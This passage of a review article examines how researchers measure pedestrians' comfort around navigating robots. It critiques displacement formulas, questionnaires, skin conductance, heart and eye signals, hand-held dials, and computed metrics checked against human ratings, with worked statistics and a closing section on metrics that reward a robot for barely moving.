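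The choice of baseline matters more. Hirose and colleagues compare the moving robot with a stationary one, not an absent one, though they mention other possible comparisons. A robot parked in the middle of a corridor therefore has a perturbation of zero by definition, even though everyone walks around it. The formula also covers only the nearest moving person, so the two people in conversation would not count even if the robot drove between them.

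Hirose and colleagues designed the formula as a penalty for training a robot, together with a second penalty for entering personal space. To train the predictions, they had robots built on vacuum-cleaner bases drive around offices for 75 hours and record more than 4,000 encounters. In test runs, collisions with pedestrians fell from 20 with an earlier method that had neither penalty to 1 with both. Time spent in people's personal space fell from 85 to 58 seconds, and the 17 people who rated the robots preferred the new one. These results don't validate displacement as a measure of comfort, because the researchers tested the two penalties together and did not report how far the robots actually pushed people.

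A predicted baseline also depends on the accuracy of the prediction. Stratton and colleagues tested four prediction methods on people working in a small room with a robot. Looking up to 4.8 seconds ahead, the methods were wrong by 0.93 to 1.51 m on average. An estimated displacement of 30 cm in a room like this would tell us very little, because it is much smaller than the average error. People walking along an office corridor are easier to predict.

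Even a perfect estimate would not show whether the robot had been inconsiderate. Biswas and colleagues describe a person walking down the middle of a supermarket aisle who moves over when somebody comes the other way. She has deviated from her preferred path, but they regard this as ordinary negotiation of space, not the other person's fault. They would judge a laundry robot in a hospital more strictly, because it should not hold up nurses, or people in wheelchairs who find it difficult to change course. Moving aside by half a metre, which is trivial in the aisle, may be too much on the ward, so a researcher has to decide beforehand how much yielding is reasonable for the people concerned.

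### What people did around real robots

Laboratory studies usually give participants a task, so that they cross the robot's path for reasons of their own. In *Effects of Distinct Robot Navigation Strategies on Human Behavior in a Crowded Environment*, Mavrogiannis, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) studied 105 people, who moved freely between six stations in groups of three, following a set procedure, while a robot did the same. The robot used one of three navigation strategies: a standard collision-avoidance algorithm, a method called Social Momentum that aims for legible motion, or remote control by a human operator. The operator condition shows how much the robot still disturbs people when its steering is humanlike.

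The researchers measured acceleration and energy, but later authors disagree about whose movement these describe. *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* presents both as measures of the robot's motion, while Day and Karamouzas describe the energy as the humans'. A low value would mean that the robot moved smoothly or slowly on the first reading, and that people were undisturbed or obstructed on the second. Researchers who report these measures should state whose movement they describe.

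In a January 2026 paper, Stratton and colleagues measured both sides. Their analysis covers 80 people in pairs, half at the University of Michigan and half at a laboratory in Toulouse. Each pair built towers from coloured blocks at six small tables around a 3.5 by 3.5 m square, while a robot drove from table to table at up to 0.3 m/s. The researchers told participants that the robot was monitoring their progress, which may itself have caused some unease. In each of five rounds the robot used a different way of predicting human motion, and in one round it did not perceive the people at all. After every round the participants rated their workload and discomfort on standard questionnaires.

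The researchers expected direct human paths to go with low workload, and low human acceleration with low discomfort. One result fits what they expected. The planner that assumed people would cooperate in avoiding collisions produced the least direct human paths, and people found it more uncomfortable than two of the simpler methods and more frustrating than one of them.

However, people's acceleration was lowest around the robot that could not perceive them, even though they reported significantly more discomfort with it than with a learned prediction model that made them accelerate more. Some commented that the robot "seemed more predictable". It seems that people can move smoothly around a robot because they have worked out that it will never yield, even if they are uncomfortable with it.

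The human paths alone would also have given the wrong answer about which of the two sites was more comfortable. People in Michigan took more direct paths than those in Toulouse and accelerated less, but reported more discomfort. The Michigan robot weighed about 25 kg and the one in Toulouse about 227 kg. Stratton and colleagues suggest that people in Michigan often ignored the smaller robot and reached around it to place their blocks, and that it then got stuck near the tables and repeatedly blocked them. This explanation remains a guess because, as the researchers acknowledge, the sites differed in more than robot size.

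The study also has a more direct measure of who gave way, called responsibility. It is positive when one party changes course to avoid a future collision, zero when it does nothing to avoid one, and negative when it steers further into the other's way. The robot gave way more than people did in both Toulouse and Michigan. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 towards people, and people averaged 0.02 towards the robot. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.03 and people averaged −0.04, which means that people on average made collisions slightly more likely.

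In an exploratory analysis, people at both sites moved faster when the robot's path was less direct. In Toulouse, but not in Michigan, people's paths tended to be more irregular when the robot's path was straighter. Faster and more direct robot motion also went with more discomfort in Toulouse. A low irregularity score for the robot may therefore partly reflect inconvenience that it passed on to others.

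In both experiments in *Comfortable Crossing Strategies for Robots* (2024), people were most comfortable when the robot kept straight or stopped. In the first, a humanoid robot and a person crossed paths at various angles, and the robot sometimes accelerated. People strayed further from a straight line when the robot reached the crossing point earlier, sped up, or left its own straight path. Having to deviate was less comfortable for them and took more effort. The second experiment used an industrial vehicle at different speeds. The researchers conclude that comfort depends more on how predictable the robot is than on distance alone.

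This is consistent with the example of the courteous detour, because the two people in conversation are standing still, and a robot that drives straight between them interrupts them however predictable it is. Someone whose path crosses the robot's, however, has to judge where it will be in two seconds, and a polite swerve makes that harder. Straight driving helps her only as long as she can keep walking, and a robot that reaches the crossing point first may prevent that. In these experiments, deviation in the person's own path was associated with discomfort and effort, so it is a better sign of an inconsiderate robot than irregularity in the robot's path. Stopping, the robot's other comfortable option, hardly shows in its path at all. A robot that waits while facing its goal has an angle of zero, and in versions of the formula that use velocity instead of heading, the angle of a stationary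 robot is undefined.

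## How far can questionnaires and bodily signals be trusted?

Only the bystander can report whether she minded having to step aside. Researchers usually ask her, and some also record how her body reacts. Both methods can go wrong. Researchers also check computed measures against people's answers, so errors in the answers make those checks less reliable.

### Whose state do the questions describe?

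The simplest instrument is a single comfort rating. In *Psychological Effects of Behavior Patterns of a Mobile Personal Robot*, Butler and Agah (2001) asked 40 people to rate from 1 to 5 how comfortable they were with a robot that approached them, passed them or worked near them. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) still used this format in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, asking 32 volunteers for one rating from 1 to 5 each time a robot passed them in a hallway.

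Many of the named questionnaires measure how people see the robot rather than how they feel. In the Godspeed questionnaire, published by Bartneck and colleagues in 2009, people choose a point between two opposite words for each item. Four of its five parts describe the robot, and the fifth, perceived safety, describes the respondent. In the Robotic Social Attributes Scale of 2017, people rate how well 18 words fit the robot, in three groups called warmth, competence and discomfort. Despite its name, the discomfort group also describes the robot, with words such as "awkward" and "scary". The short form of the Perceived Social Intelligence scales has 20 statements about how well the robot understands and treats people.

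| Instrument | Typical question, paraphrased | Whom the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single comfort rating | How comfortable were you as the robot passed? | The respondent |
| Godspeed, perceived safety | Do you feel anxious or relaxed? | The respondent |
| Godspeed, other parts | Is the robot unpleasant or pleasant, machine-like or human-like? | The robot |
| Robotic Social Attributes Scale | How well does "awkward" describe the robot? | The robot |
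| Perceived Social Intelligence | Does the robot notice people and adapt to what they do? | The robot |

Under the usual definition of comfort, only the first two rows address it directly. The others may help explain why someone was uncomfortable, but a person can find a robot clever and likeable and still want it to stay away from her.

### Five questions about the same pass

Two experiments in Bosch laboratories, one in Germany and one in California, tested how much the choice of question matters. In each, 40 people stood in a mock hallway 2.9 m wide while a robot drove at 0.6 m/s, either straight towards them, stopping 0.5 to 1.1 m away, or past them, 0.2 to 0.6 m to one side. The Germans met a box-shaped transport robot about a metre tall. The participants in California, mostly Americans, met Beam, a screen on a wheeled stand nearly 1.6 m tall. The screen was blank for half of them and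 showed the other half the live face of an employee, who was secretly steering.

After each of ten runs in random order, people answered the same five questions on five-point scales: how uncomfortable they had felt, whether the robot had moved as they expected, whether the situation seemed safe, whether they accepted how the robot moved, and whether it had come too close. The researchers treated all five as ways of asking whether the distance was appropriate.

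Answers to the different questions were correlated, with coefficients between 0.42 and 0.81, but the average scores differed between questions at every distance. Some difference is expected, because a 4 on a scale that ends in "not too close at all" need not mean the same as a 4 for agreeing that the robot moved well. But if the scales differed only by a constant amount, the same question would have the lowest average at every distance, and here the lowest-scoring question changed with the distance. A researcher looking for the smallest distance with an acceptable average would therefore find a different distance with each question.

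The transport robot scored best of the three versions when people judged whether it had come too close, and worst when they rated their comfort. The researchers conclude that the choice of question could make the same robot rank as the most or the least appropriate. Their data only partly support this, because the robots' comfort ratings did not differ significantly. Safety ratings are a better example. In the sideways passes, people thought the transport robot kept a better distance than Beam with a face, but felt significantly less safe with it. Even this result is weaker than it looks, because the analysis appears to treat each person's five ratings as coming from five people, and the participants who rated the two robots differed in nationality. There is stronger evidence that the question affects which distance seems acceptable than that it reverses a ranking of robots.

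Comparing Beam with and without a face gave some evidence that ratings of a robot's character are a poor substitute for asking about the pass itself. People who saw the face found the robot more animate, but no more likeable, familiar or human-like, than people who saw a blank screen. When the robot passed at 30 cm, however, those who saw the face gave clearly better scores over the five questions combined. With 20 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference in likeability.

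The researchers recommend averaging the five answers into one broader scale. That would make studies easier to compare, but would give a middling score to a robot that keeps a good distance but frightens people. For bystander comfort, it seems better to also report the comfort question separately.

### Can a questionnaire tell a considerate robot from an ordinary one?

Honour, Banisetty and Feil-Seifer, in *Perceived Social Intelligence*, tested whether the 20-statement short form can distinguish socially aware path-planning software from a standard planner. They randomly assigned 70 people to one of the two planners and showed them three simple overhead animations of a robot moving among people. The participants were therefore onlookers with no personal stake in the robot's behaviour.

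In the first scene, the socially aware robot joined the end of a queue, while the standard one cut in at the front. In the second, the socially aware robot joined a circle of people at an open spot, while the standard one pushed into the middle. The socially aware planner got significantly higher ratings in both scenes. Based on the published statistics, the choice of planner accounts for about 13% of the variation in ratings for the queue and 16% for the group, which are fairly large effects.

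The third scene was an art gallery, where the standard robot stopped in front of a person who was looking at a picture. Ratings of the standard and socially aware robots did not differ. Honour and colleagues conclude that the scales detect gross violations but not minor ones, possibly because a small slight matters less to an onlooker. They also acknowledge that the socially aware robot left the person more room but then stood closer to the picture than she did, which viewers may have considered rude as well. The animation, rather than the questionnaire, may therefore explain why the ratings did not differ.

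The test also does not show that 20 statements are needed, because the study included no shorter questionnaire for comparison. Most people would call a robot that jumps a queue rude if asked a single question. Honour and colleagues argue that Godspeed misses social intelligence because it measures intelligence in general, but they did not give Godspeed to their participants.

### Weak points of asking, and some remedies

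Single questions are vulnerable to chance. A participant may misread the question, or hesitate between 3 and 4 and pick one. The usual remedy is to ask several questions about the same thing and average the answers, as in *CALM* (2026), where 41 people gave five comfort ratings for each approach by a robot with its arm in one of four positions. Researchers check whether such answers belong together with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r* it is approximately

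*α* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In *CALM*, alpha was 0.898, which implies an average correlation between questions of about 0.64. The same formula roughly estimates how reliable fewer or more questions of this kind would be. The last column of the table assumes 24 passes per person, as in the study of personal space by Neggers and colleagues.

| Questions per pass | Estimated reliability | Answers over 24 passes |
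|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 72 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 120 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 480 |

Most of the gain comes from the second and third questions. A researcher can also make up for an unreliable question by asking more people. On these figures, comparing two groups would take about 40% more participants with one question than with five. If passers-by will stop for only a few seconds, asking many people one question is probably better.

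A scale can have a high alpha without being valid. Twenty questions with an average correlation of only 0.3 also reach an alpha of 0.90, and answers can correlate strongly even when all the questions measure something other than comfort. Many scales in this field have never been tested for validity. The rating in Jafari and colleagues runs from 1 for the most dangerous encounter to 5 for the most comfortable, so it is unclear how someone who felt perfectly safe but annoyed should answer. Francis and colleagues recommend trying out successive versions of a questionnaire and dropping questions that prove unreliable. They also suggest answer options that match the question, such as "unsafe" to "safe" instead of degrees of agreement, with an option for "not applicable". Researchers can also check a scale by giving it to people in clearly different situations, as Honour and colleagues did with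 the queue.

These improvements make questionnaires longer, and Francis and colleagues warn that answers become less reliable as a survey gets longer. They also warn that people are less willing to take part when surveys are frequent. Researchers can reduce this demand on participants' time and patience, called response burden, by keeping two or three questions that worked well in a pilot study and saving the long questionnaire for the end. Repeating a few questions to check test-retest reliability is still worthwhile.

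Participants may also want to please the experimenter, or may already like robots. Jafari and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and expected their ratings to be too favourable. Twenty of the 32 already knew mobile robots, and the group's average trust in them before the trials was 3.84 out of 5. If such a bias raises the ratings of two robots equally, the robots can still be compared, but a threshold based on those ratings would be unreliable, because a distance that earns an average of 4 from enthusiasts might earn 3 from everyone else. Researchers can make the answer they hope for harder to guess by showing each person only one robot, as Honour and colleagues did, by putting the runs in random order, and by balancing favourable statements with unfavourable ones. Having someone other than the robot's designer collect the answers should help too.

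Memory is another problem, because people answer after the event. Repiso, Garrell and Sanfeliu, in *Real-Life Experiment Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Collaborative Navigation Tasks*, observed that people without a background in robotics tend to forget about the task they have just finished if the questions are generic. The researchers therefore adapt each question to the task. Their participants were working with the robot, but the same approach should suit bystanders. "How comfortable were you when the robot passed you at the door?" is easier to answer than a question about the robot in general.

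Asking participants after every pass leaves them less to remember, but their answers may then depend on earlier passes. In the experiment by Jafari and colleagues, half the participants met a robot moving at 1.4 m/s and half met one moving at 2.8 m/s, five times each. After the first pass, the average ratings were 4.25 for the slower robot and 3.44 for the faster one. After the fifth, both were 3.81. Neither trend is statistically significant, and with 16 people per speed, both may be due to chance. Still, researchers who asked only once would have reported a large effect of speed after the first pass and none after the fifth. When researchers ask repeatedly, they should publish the ratings for each pass, not only the overall average.

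Asking people questions during an encounter avoids relying on their memory, but it disrupts the encounter. Researchers can also ask people to think aloud, which works best when they have little else to do, such as when they are standing beside a robot. Someone who is walking and talking to a colleague can't think aloud, but sensors could record her reactions without interrupting her.

### What bodily signals record

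Skin conductance, measured by electrodes on the hand or forearm, rises when the sweat glands become more active, but the rise comes after a delay. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of extra robotic arms moving close to a person's body, used the five seconds before an event as the baseline and took the highest value between one and five seconds after it. If a robot and a person approach each other in a corridor at a combined 2 m/s, their relative position changes by 2 to 10 m during that delay, so it is difficult to say which moment the person reacted to. Walking adds further errors because it involves much more movement than standing, and even standing participants can move enough to spoil a measurement. *Touching a Mechanical Body*, in which people stood and touched a robot, used video to find and discard trials where someone had lost their balance, turned or scratched near the electrodes.

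Heart sensors record how fast the heart beats and how much the interval between beats varies. This variability often falls under stress, but it is also lower in older people, as *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) mentions. A comparison of two robots should therefore use the same people for both, or at least groups of similar age. The same paper found no significant effect of robotic touch on either heart measure, and notes that other studies found none either. Walking faster to get out of a robot's way will raise the heart rate, whether or not the person minds.

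Cameras can record facial expressions without touching anyone, but only while the face is in view. People also differ in how much emotion they show, so a blank expression is weak evidence of how someone feels.

Even a perfect recording of skin conductance can't separate pleasure from discomfort, because it measures arousal, meaning how strongly the body is activated, and both can be arousing. In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), skin conductance rose when people touched a robot gently, which they described as comforting and encouraging. It did not rise when they held the robot on their lap, which most said felt like holding a baby but which the researchers suspect may have been stressful. Using skin conductance to measure discomfort would therefore have wrongly ranked gentle touch as less comfortable than holding the robot.

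Heart rate can mislead in the other direction. In *Electrocardiographic activity depends on the relative position between intimate persons*, Mukai, Isomura and colleagues (2024) had people stand still with a friend at various positions around them. People were most uncomfortable when the friend stood face to face with them, but their heart rate was also lowest and its variability highest in that position. Most people would take those readings as signs of relaxation. The study involved friends rather than robots, but it shows that a slow heartbeat doesn't prove someone is comfortable.

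### Comparing sensors with ratings

*SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eye movements and pupil size can predict comfort ratings near a robot. It built on an earlier experiment in which ten people talked to a human experimenter at distances from 2 m down to 0.5 m. In that experiment, gaze predicted comfort better than heart rate or skin conductance, and the best model reached an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The earlier experiment counted any rating below 10 out of 10 as uncomfortable, so it mostly distinguished complete comfort from anything less.

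In the new experiment, 19 people wearing eye-tracking glasses sat and chatted with Ameca, a humanoid robot 1.87 m tall, for three minutes at each of four distances. Everyone began at 2 m and moved closer, so the effect of distance can't be separated from that of getting used to the robot. The average comfort rating fell only from 8.3 out of 10 at 2 m to 7.6 at 0.5 m. Kushina and colleagues lowered the boundary for "comfortable" to 8 and trained eight kinds of model to predict which side of it a person's rating fell on. The best, a decision tree, reached an F1 score of 0.73 on people it had not been trained on. They take this as a sign that simple rules based on eye measurements can estimate comfort.

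The published figures give little reason for optimism. They imply that the tree classified 51 of 76 recordings correctly, but 49 of the recordings belonged to the same class. Assigning every recording to that class, without using any eye data, would have got 49 right and an F1 score of 0.78. The other seven models did worse than this on both measures. The most useful signal was pupil size in the experiment with the robot, but the distribution of gaze in the one with the human. Pupils also react to light, so the researchers kept the lighting constant, which isn't possible for a person walking past windows.

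### A dial in the hand

A hand-held dial lets people report their comfort continuously, so researchers don't have to infer it from sweat or pupils. In *Methodological Issues Using a Comfort Level Device in Human-Robot Interactions*, Koay, Walters and Dautenhahn describe a 2004 trial in which 28 adults used a version with a slider in a simulated living room. The slider had a happy face at one end and a sad face at the other, and a computer recorded its position about ten times a second. In the first task, participants remembered book titles while walking from a table to a whiteboard as a PeopleBot moved around the room.

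Most of the people analysed disliked it when the robot blocked their way, moved behind them, or headed towards them on a collision course. Two people used the slider to signal discomfort when the robot was behind them, but they went on writing and their posture showed no discomfort, so an observer with only the video would have counted them as comfortable.

Koay and colleagues considered only seven of the 28 participants' data very reliable. Most people forgot the device after the first task, and many left it on the table during the second. One man accidentally moved the slider while opening a pen, which registered as a change in comfort. Interference from the cameras also produced false spikes, so the researchers removed any jump larger than those the person had made while trying out the slider. That filter could also have removed a real reaction from someone who was startled and pushed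 the slider unusually fast.

Better electronics would solve the interference, and reminders might help people who forget to use the dial, though each reminder is another interruption. Checking every peak against the video, as Koay and colleagues did, is a good way to catch accidental movements. But a dial, like electrodes and eye-tracking glasses, requires people who have agreed in advance to take part and know that a researcher is watching their reactions to the robot, which excludes most bystanders outside a laboratory.

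## Do computed scores agree with people's ratings?

A computed score can stand in for a questionnaire only if it rises and falls with people's ratings. Two studies from 2025 tested this by calculating many scores for recorded robot runs and comparing them with ratings of the same runs. In both studies, the raters were spectators who watched the robot on a screen.

### Eleven measures and 24 runs

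For *Metrics vs Surveys*, a small wheeled robot drove through eight scenarios in a laboratory area of 4 by 5 m. People walked towards it, crossed its path, appeared from behind a corner or, in one scenario, deliberately got in its way. The researchers recorded three runs of each scenario with different steering settings and calculated 11 measures for each run. Seven concern people, including the share of time in each of Hall's zones, the average distance to the nearest person, and "social work", which adds up the imaginary forces that push robot and people apart in a standard model of crowds. The other four are time to goal, path length, average speed and cumulative heading changes.

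Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France then watched overhead animations of the runs. They rated each run from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people. They did not rate comfort. The closest measure was friendliness, which the researchers define by how much the robot disturbs people.

The researchers first checked whether the measures and the ratings sort the runs into the same groups. An algorithm that puts similar runs together split the 24 runs into two groups based on the ratings, and again based on the measures. The adjusted Rand index shows how well two such groupings match. It considers every pair of runs, and counts a pair as agreement if both groupings put the two runs together or both keep them apart. If *R* is the share of pairs in agreement and *E* is the share that chance alone would produce, the index is

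*ARI* = (*R* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. For example, suppose two groupings of 24 runs differ on three runs, and the groups are roughly equal in size. Of the 276 pairs of runs, the groupings disagree on the 63 that combine one of those three runs with one of the other 21, so *R* is 213/276, or 0.77. *E* is about 0.50, so the index is 0.54.

With all 11 measures, the index was −0.04, no better than sorting the runs at random. The researchers then tried all 2,047 subsets of the measures. The best subset reached 0.54, the same value as in the example. It combined average speed, social work per second, the shares of time in the intimate and personal zones, and the average distance to the nearest person. The next two reached 0.42.

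This improvement is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the best subset on the same 24 runs they used to score it. Among 2,047 random splits of 24 runs into two nearly equal groups, about one would match the ratings this well. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the 2,047 subsets overlap and so aren't separate attempts. A better test would choose the subset on seven scenarios, score it on the eighth, and repeat this for each scenario.

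The researchers' scaling could also have hidden some agreement. In each scenario, they gave a 1 to the run with the best value on a measure and less to the other two, but they divided the ratings by 5. If spectators disliked all three runs around the corner, all three ratings would be low, but the best run on each measure would still receive a 1.

The researchers also compared each measure with each rating. Distance to the nearest person and time in some of Hall's zones correlated with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight. Average speed correlated only with foresight. Social work, the most elaborate measure, did not correlate consistently with any rating. Eleven measures and four ratings make 44 comparisons, and about two of those would look significant by chance, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single result.

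Only time to goal tracked people's ratings of smoothness. Cumulative heading changes did not, although the researchers had expected them to. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) points out that measures of the robot's own motion rest on the assumption that considerate robots can keep up their speed or move more smoothly. These ratings give that assumption little support. The researchers themselves recommend their selection of measures for preliminary screening and still regard surveys as the gold standard for final validation.

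### A metric trained on ratings

In the other study, *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) used far more recordings. They collected 182 real and 4,245 simulated robot trajectories in rooms 6 to 10 m wide, and made further versions by removing walls. Raters watched a video of each trajectory with a short description of the robot's task, such as looking for a fire extinguisher, then moved a slider between "extremely bad" (0) and "extremely good" (1). After the researchers excluded some raters, 4,402 scored trajectories remained.

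Most of them were used to train a metric. For each moment of a run, the metric receives the positions of the robot, people and objects, along with hand-crafted measures such as intrusions and collisions. A language model also converts the task description into numbers for qualities such as urgency, risk and the distance the robot should keep from people. A recurrent neural network reads all these inputs step by step, updating a summary as it goes. After the last step, a smaller network turns the summary into one score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between their scores and the raters' scores.

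The researchers tested the learned metric on 211 trajectories held out of training. The table shows how closely it and some of the hand-crafted measures followed the raters' scores. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits the relationship, while Spearman's measures only how well the rank orders agree.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
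| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Collisions with objects | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Intrusion share, threshold 0.4 m | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Intrusion share, threshold 0.6 m | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Intrusion share, threshold 0.8 m | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Minimum distance to people | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Cumulative heading changes | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Learned metric | 0.80 | 0.68 |

These numbers can be converted into how often each measure would correctly pick which of two random trajectories raters scored higher. If the values followed a bell curve, the intrusion share at 0.4 m would be right about 60% of the time, the learned metric about 79%, and heading changes no more often than chance.

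A single correlation can mislead. Minimum distance, for example, has almost no linear relationship with the scores, but it ranks the trajectories about as well as the intrusion share does. This is probably because extra distance matters when the robot is close but hardly at all when it is several metres away, as people in the corridor experiments also reported.

Scores computed with the smallest threshold matched the raters' judgements best, whereas the Dutch corridor studies suggested 80 or 90 cm between centres. The two findings may be compatible, because 80 cm between centres was only 36 cm between edges for the robot used. Another possibility is that spectators notice a pass only when it looks like a near miss.

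The difference between 0.80 and −0.32 exaggerates the advantage of training a network, because the table scores each hand-crafted measure alone, while the learned metric combines many of them and was trained on thousands of ratings. A simple weighted sum of the same measures, fitted to the same ratings, would be a fairer comparison. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues retrained the network without certain groups of inputs, which shows how much it depends on the hand-crafted measures. With all inputs, the average error was 0.160. It rose to about 0.19 without the intrusion measures, and by the same amount without the collision measures or the information about success. Leaving out a group of the numbers that describe the task raised it to at most 0.165.

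An average error of 0.160 is considerable on a scale from 0 to 1, but part of it comes from the raters. Many of the scores are one person's opinion of one video, which no metric could predict exactly. On a few control videos shown to every rater, the learned metric differed from the group's average score by only 0.053, so it seems to predict this group's average opinion better than individual members' opinions. The researchers split the data by trajectory, not by rater, so the same people's ratings appear in training and testing. The test error therefore measures how well the metric predicts these raters' scores on new videos, and it could be larger for other people.

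Raters also judged the run as a whole, so the score doesn't measure comfort. Collisions with objects lowered their scores as much as collisions with people did. A robot could gain points by reaching its goal and avoiding the furniture without making the people in the room more comfortable.

### Who the raters were

Both studies had practical reasons for using spectators. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, the view from above let people clearly see the robot's speed, its distances and the shape of its path. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues needed thousands of varied trajectories, which would have been too expensive to record with real people. They also wanted examples of dangerous driving, which they could produce safely and ethically only in simulation, where there is no bystander to ask.

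But the raters in *Metrics vs Surveys* watched animations, which the paper acknowledges lack the psychological factor of sharing a space with the robot. Seen from above, a robot behind a person looks much like one in front of her, though people in the Dutch laboratory were clearly less comfortable with the robot behind them. The animations also have no motor noise, and a heavy robot looks no more threatening in them than a light one with the same outline. These factors can all affect comfort, so a formula that ignores them may agree better with spectators, who can't perceive them either, than with bystanders.

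Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues also removed more than half of their 49 raters. They first removed 15 who did not answer all the control questions. They compared the remaining 34 using Cohen's kappa, a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. They averaged the control-question scores of the raters who answered repeated questions most consistently, then kept the 22 people whose kappa was at least 0.2 with this average and at least 0.1 with their own repeated answers.

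The researchers used this procedure to filter out erratic and atypical ratings without being too strict. Only five questions appeared twice, so a small change of mind could make a careful rater look unreliable. By also considering agreement with the group, the researchers could keep people whose answers varied a little but who shared the general opinion.

The limit of 0.2 is lenient. Someone who ranked the videos in the same order as the others but scored them all somewhat lower would pass. The limit removes people whose judgements have little to do with the group's. Some of them were probably just clicking through the survey, but the limit would also remove a rater who consistently objected to different things from the majority, such as robots that follow a person from behind. A metric trained on the remaining ratings can then give a good score to a robot that makes such people uncomfortable.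 Researchers could use the repeated questions to identify raters who answered consistently but disagreed with the group, then publish their scores or train a separate metric on them.

### Asking the people in the room

The RESONATE testbed, from some of the same researchers as *Metrics vs Surveys*, has a better source of ratings. Trepella and colleagues compared eight steering methods in eight scenarios, running each method five times per scenario, for 320 runs. The 30 volunteers who walked among the robots also rated them for safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight, without knowing which method was steering.

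Trepella and colleagues report that distance and perceived safety were strongly correlated across the eight methods in two scenarios, "Passing" and "Crossing 1". They found a connection between heading changes and naturalness only in individual cases. Their published averages can be used to calculate the same correlations for every scenario. In the table, a good distance measure should correlate positively with perceived safety, and heading changes should correlate negatively with naturalness.

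| Scenario | Average distance and safety | Heading changes and naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | 0.67 | −0.48 |
| Overtaking | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Crossing 1 | 0.88 | −0.10 |
| Crossing 2 | −0.55 | −0.01 |
| Crossing 3 | 0.57 | −0.87 |
| Narrow Turn | 0.49 | −0.45 |
| Mixed | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Curious Person | Not rated | −0.56 |

Each correlation rests on only eight averages, so it would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and only two do. Still, greater distance went with higher perceived safety in most scenarios, which agrees with what the spectators said. "Crossing 2", in which two people cross from opposite sides, is an exception. Volunteers gave the method with the largest average distance, 0.94 m, the lowest safety rating, 1.9 out of 5, and the method with the smallest, 0.64 m, the second highest, 3.7.

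"Crossing 1" also suggests why heading changes are such a poor guide to smoothness. Two of the methods, SFM-DWA and SFM-MPPI, penalise the robot for getting in people's way, but SFM-MPPI plans ahead better. The robot turned about the same amount with both, 3.4 radians with SFM-DWA and 3.8 with SFM-MPPI. Yet people rated SFM-DWA 1.3 for naturalness and SFM-MPPI 3.7. SFM-DWA kept stopping and starting, and took 22.6 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 11.4 for SFM-MPPI. Stopping and starting lengthens the trip without adding to the heading changes, which may be why time to goal was the only measure that tracked smoothness for the spectators.

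### Predicting perceived competence

Two papers from 2026 use causal models to predict how competent a robot seems. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,964 ratings from 60 people who followed a simulated robot through a virtual-reality warehouse, as its users rather than as bystanders. The simulation paused at random moments so they could rate the robot's competence.

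The researchers drew a network with arrows showing which variables influence which others, and estimated its probabilities from the ratings. In this network, perceived competence depends on where the robot faces at the start of an eight-second period, how much it turns, whether it turns towards its goal, and whether it gets closer. For people it had not been trained on, the model correctly predicted whether the rating was high or low in 83.5% of cases, compared with 81.4% for the best earlier model. Testing on new people is harder and more informative than the test Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used.

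Diehl and colleagues left walls and pedestrians out of their model to keep it simple. It can therefore predict high competence for a robot that annoys everyone it passes on the way to its goal. The model may be useful to the person following the robot, but it can't measure bystander comfort.

Researchers can also use the model to work out how the robot should have moved. Eighty online spectators watched original and altered videos and estimated how competent the follower had found the robot. Where the model had correctly predicted low competence, the average estimate rose from 1.96 out of 5 for the original videos to 3.59 for the altered ones. The researchers call this an 83% increase, but the difference of 1.63 points is easier to interpret because the scale starts at 1.

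For half of the spectators, the researchers chose videos where the model had wrongly predicted low competence. The followers had rated the robot 4 or 5 in these videos, but spectators rated the original versions 2.69 on average. Diehl and colleagues take this as a sign that the model finds additional behaviour that an average user would want corrected. They may be right, since only one follower rated each video and may have been unusually generous. But spectators may also misjudge how an encounter felt to the person in it. Either way, spectators' ratings are not a safe substitute for participants' ratings.

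*Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified version of the model to a real robot driving through corridors. Predicted competence rose with progress towards the goal (a correlation of 0.80) and fell with the share of time the robot stood still (−0.84) and, more weakly, with path irregularity (−0.32). All of these measures were computed, and no passers-by gave ratings. Some of the agreement is built in because the model calculates competence largely from movement towards the goal.

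The researchers labeled 57 eight-second segments themselves. Their labels agreed closely with the model's predictions (kappa 0.88) when they counted a predicted probability above 0.6 as competent, but kappa was only 0.23 with a cut-off of 0.9. Even perfect agreement would not show that competence means comfort. The model predicts lower competence for a robot that waits for someone to pass, but in the crossing experiments stopping was one of the two things people found most comfortable.

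### Gaming a comfort score

A robot that never leaves its charging station makes no intrusions or heading changes, so it would rank above every working robot if only comfort scores counted. Improving a score without improving what it is meant to measure is called gaming, and it can happen unintentionally. A researcher who tunes a robot to intrude less may end up with one that hardly moves.

In the "Narrow Turn" scenario of RESONATE, a person comes round a corner towards the robot. SFM-DWA scored best of the eight methods on distance, keeping an average of 0.83 m, but it reached its goal in only one of five runs. In the other four, it stopped in the middle of the turn just as the person appeared. The volunteers gave it a fairly good 3.6 for safety but 1.0 for naturalness, the lowest possible rating.

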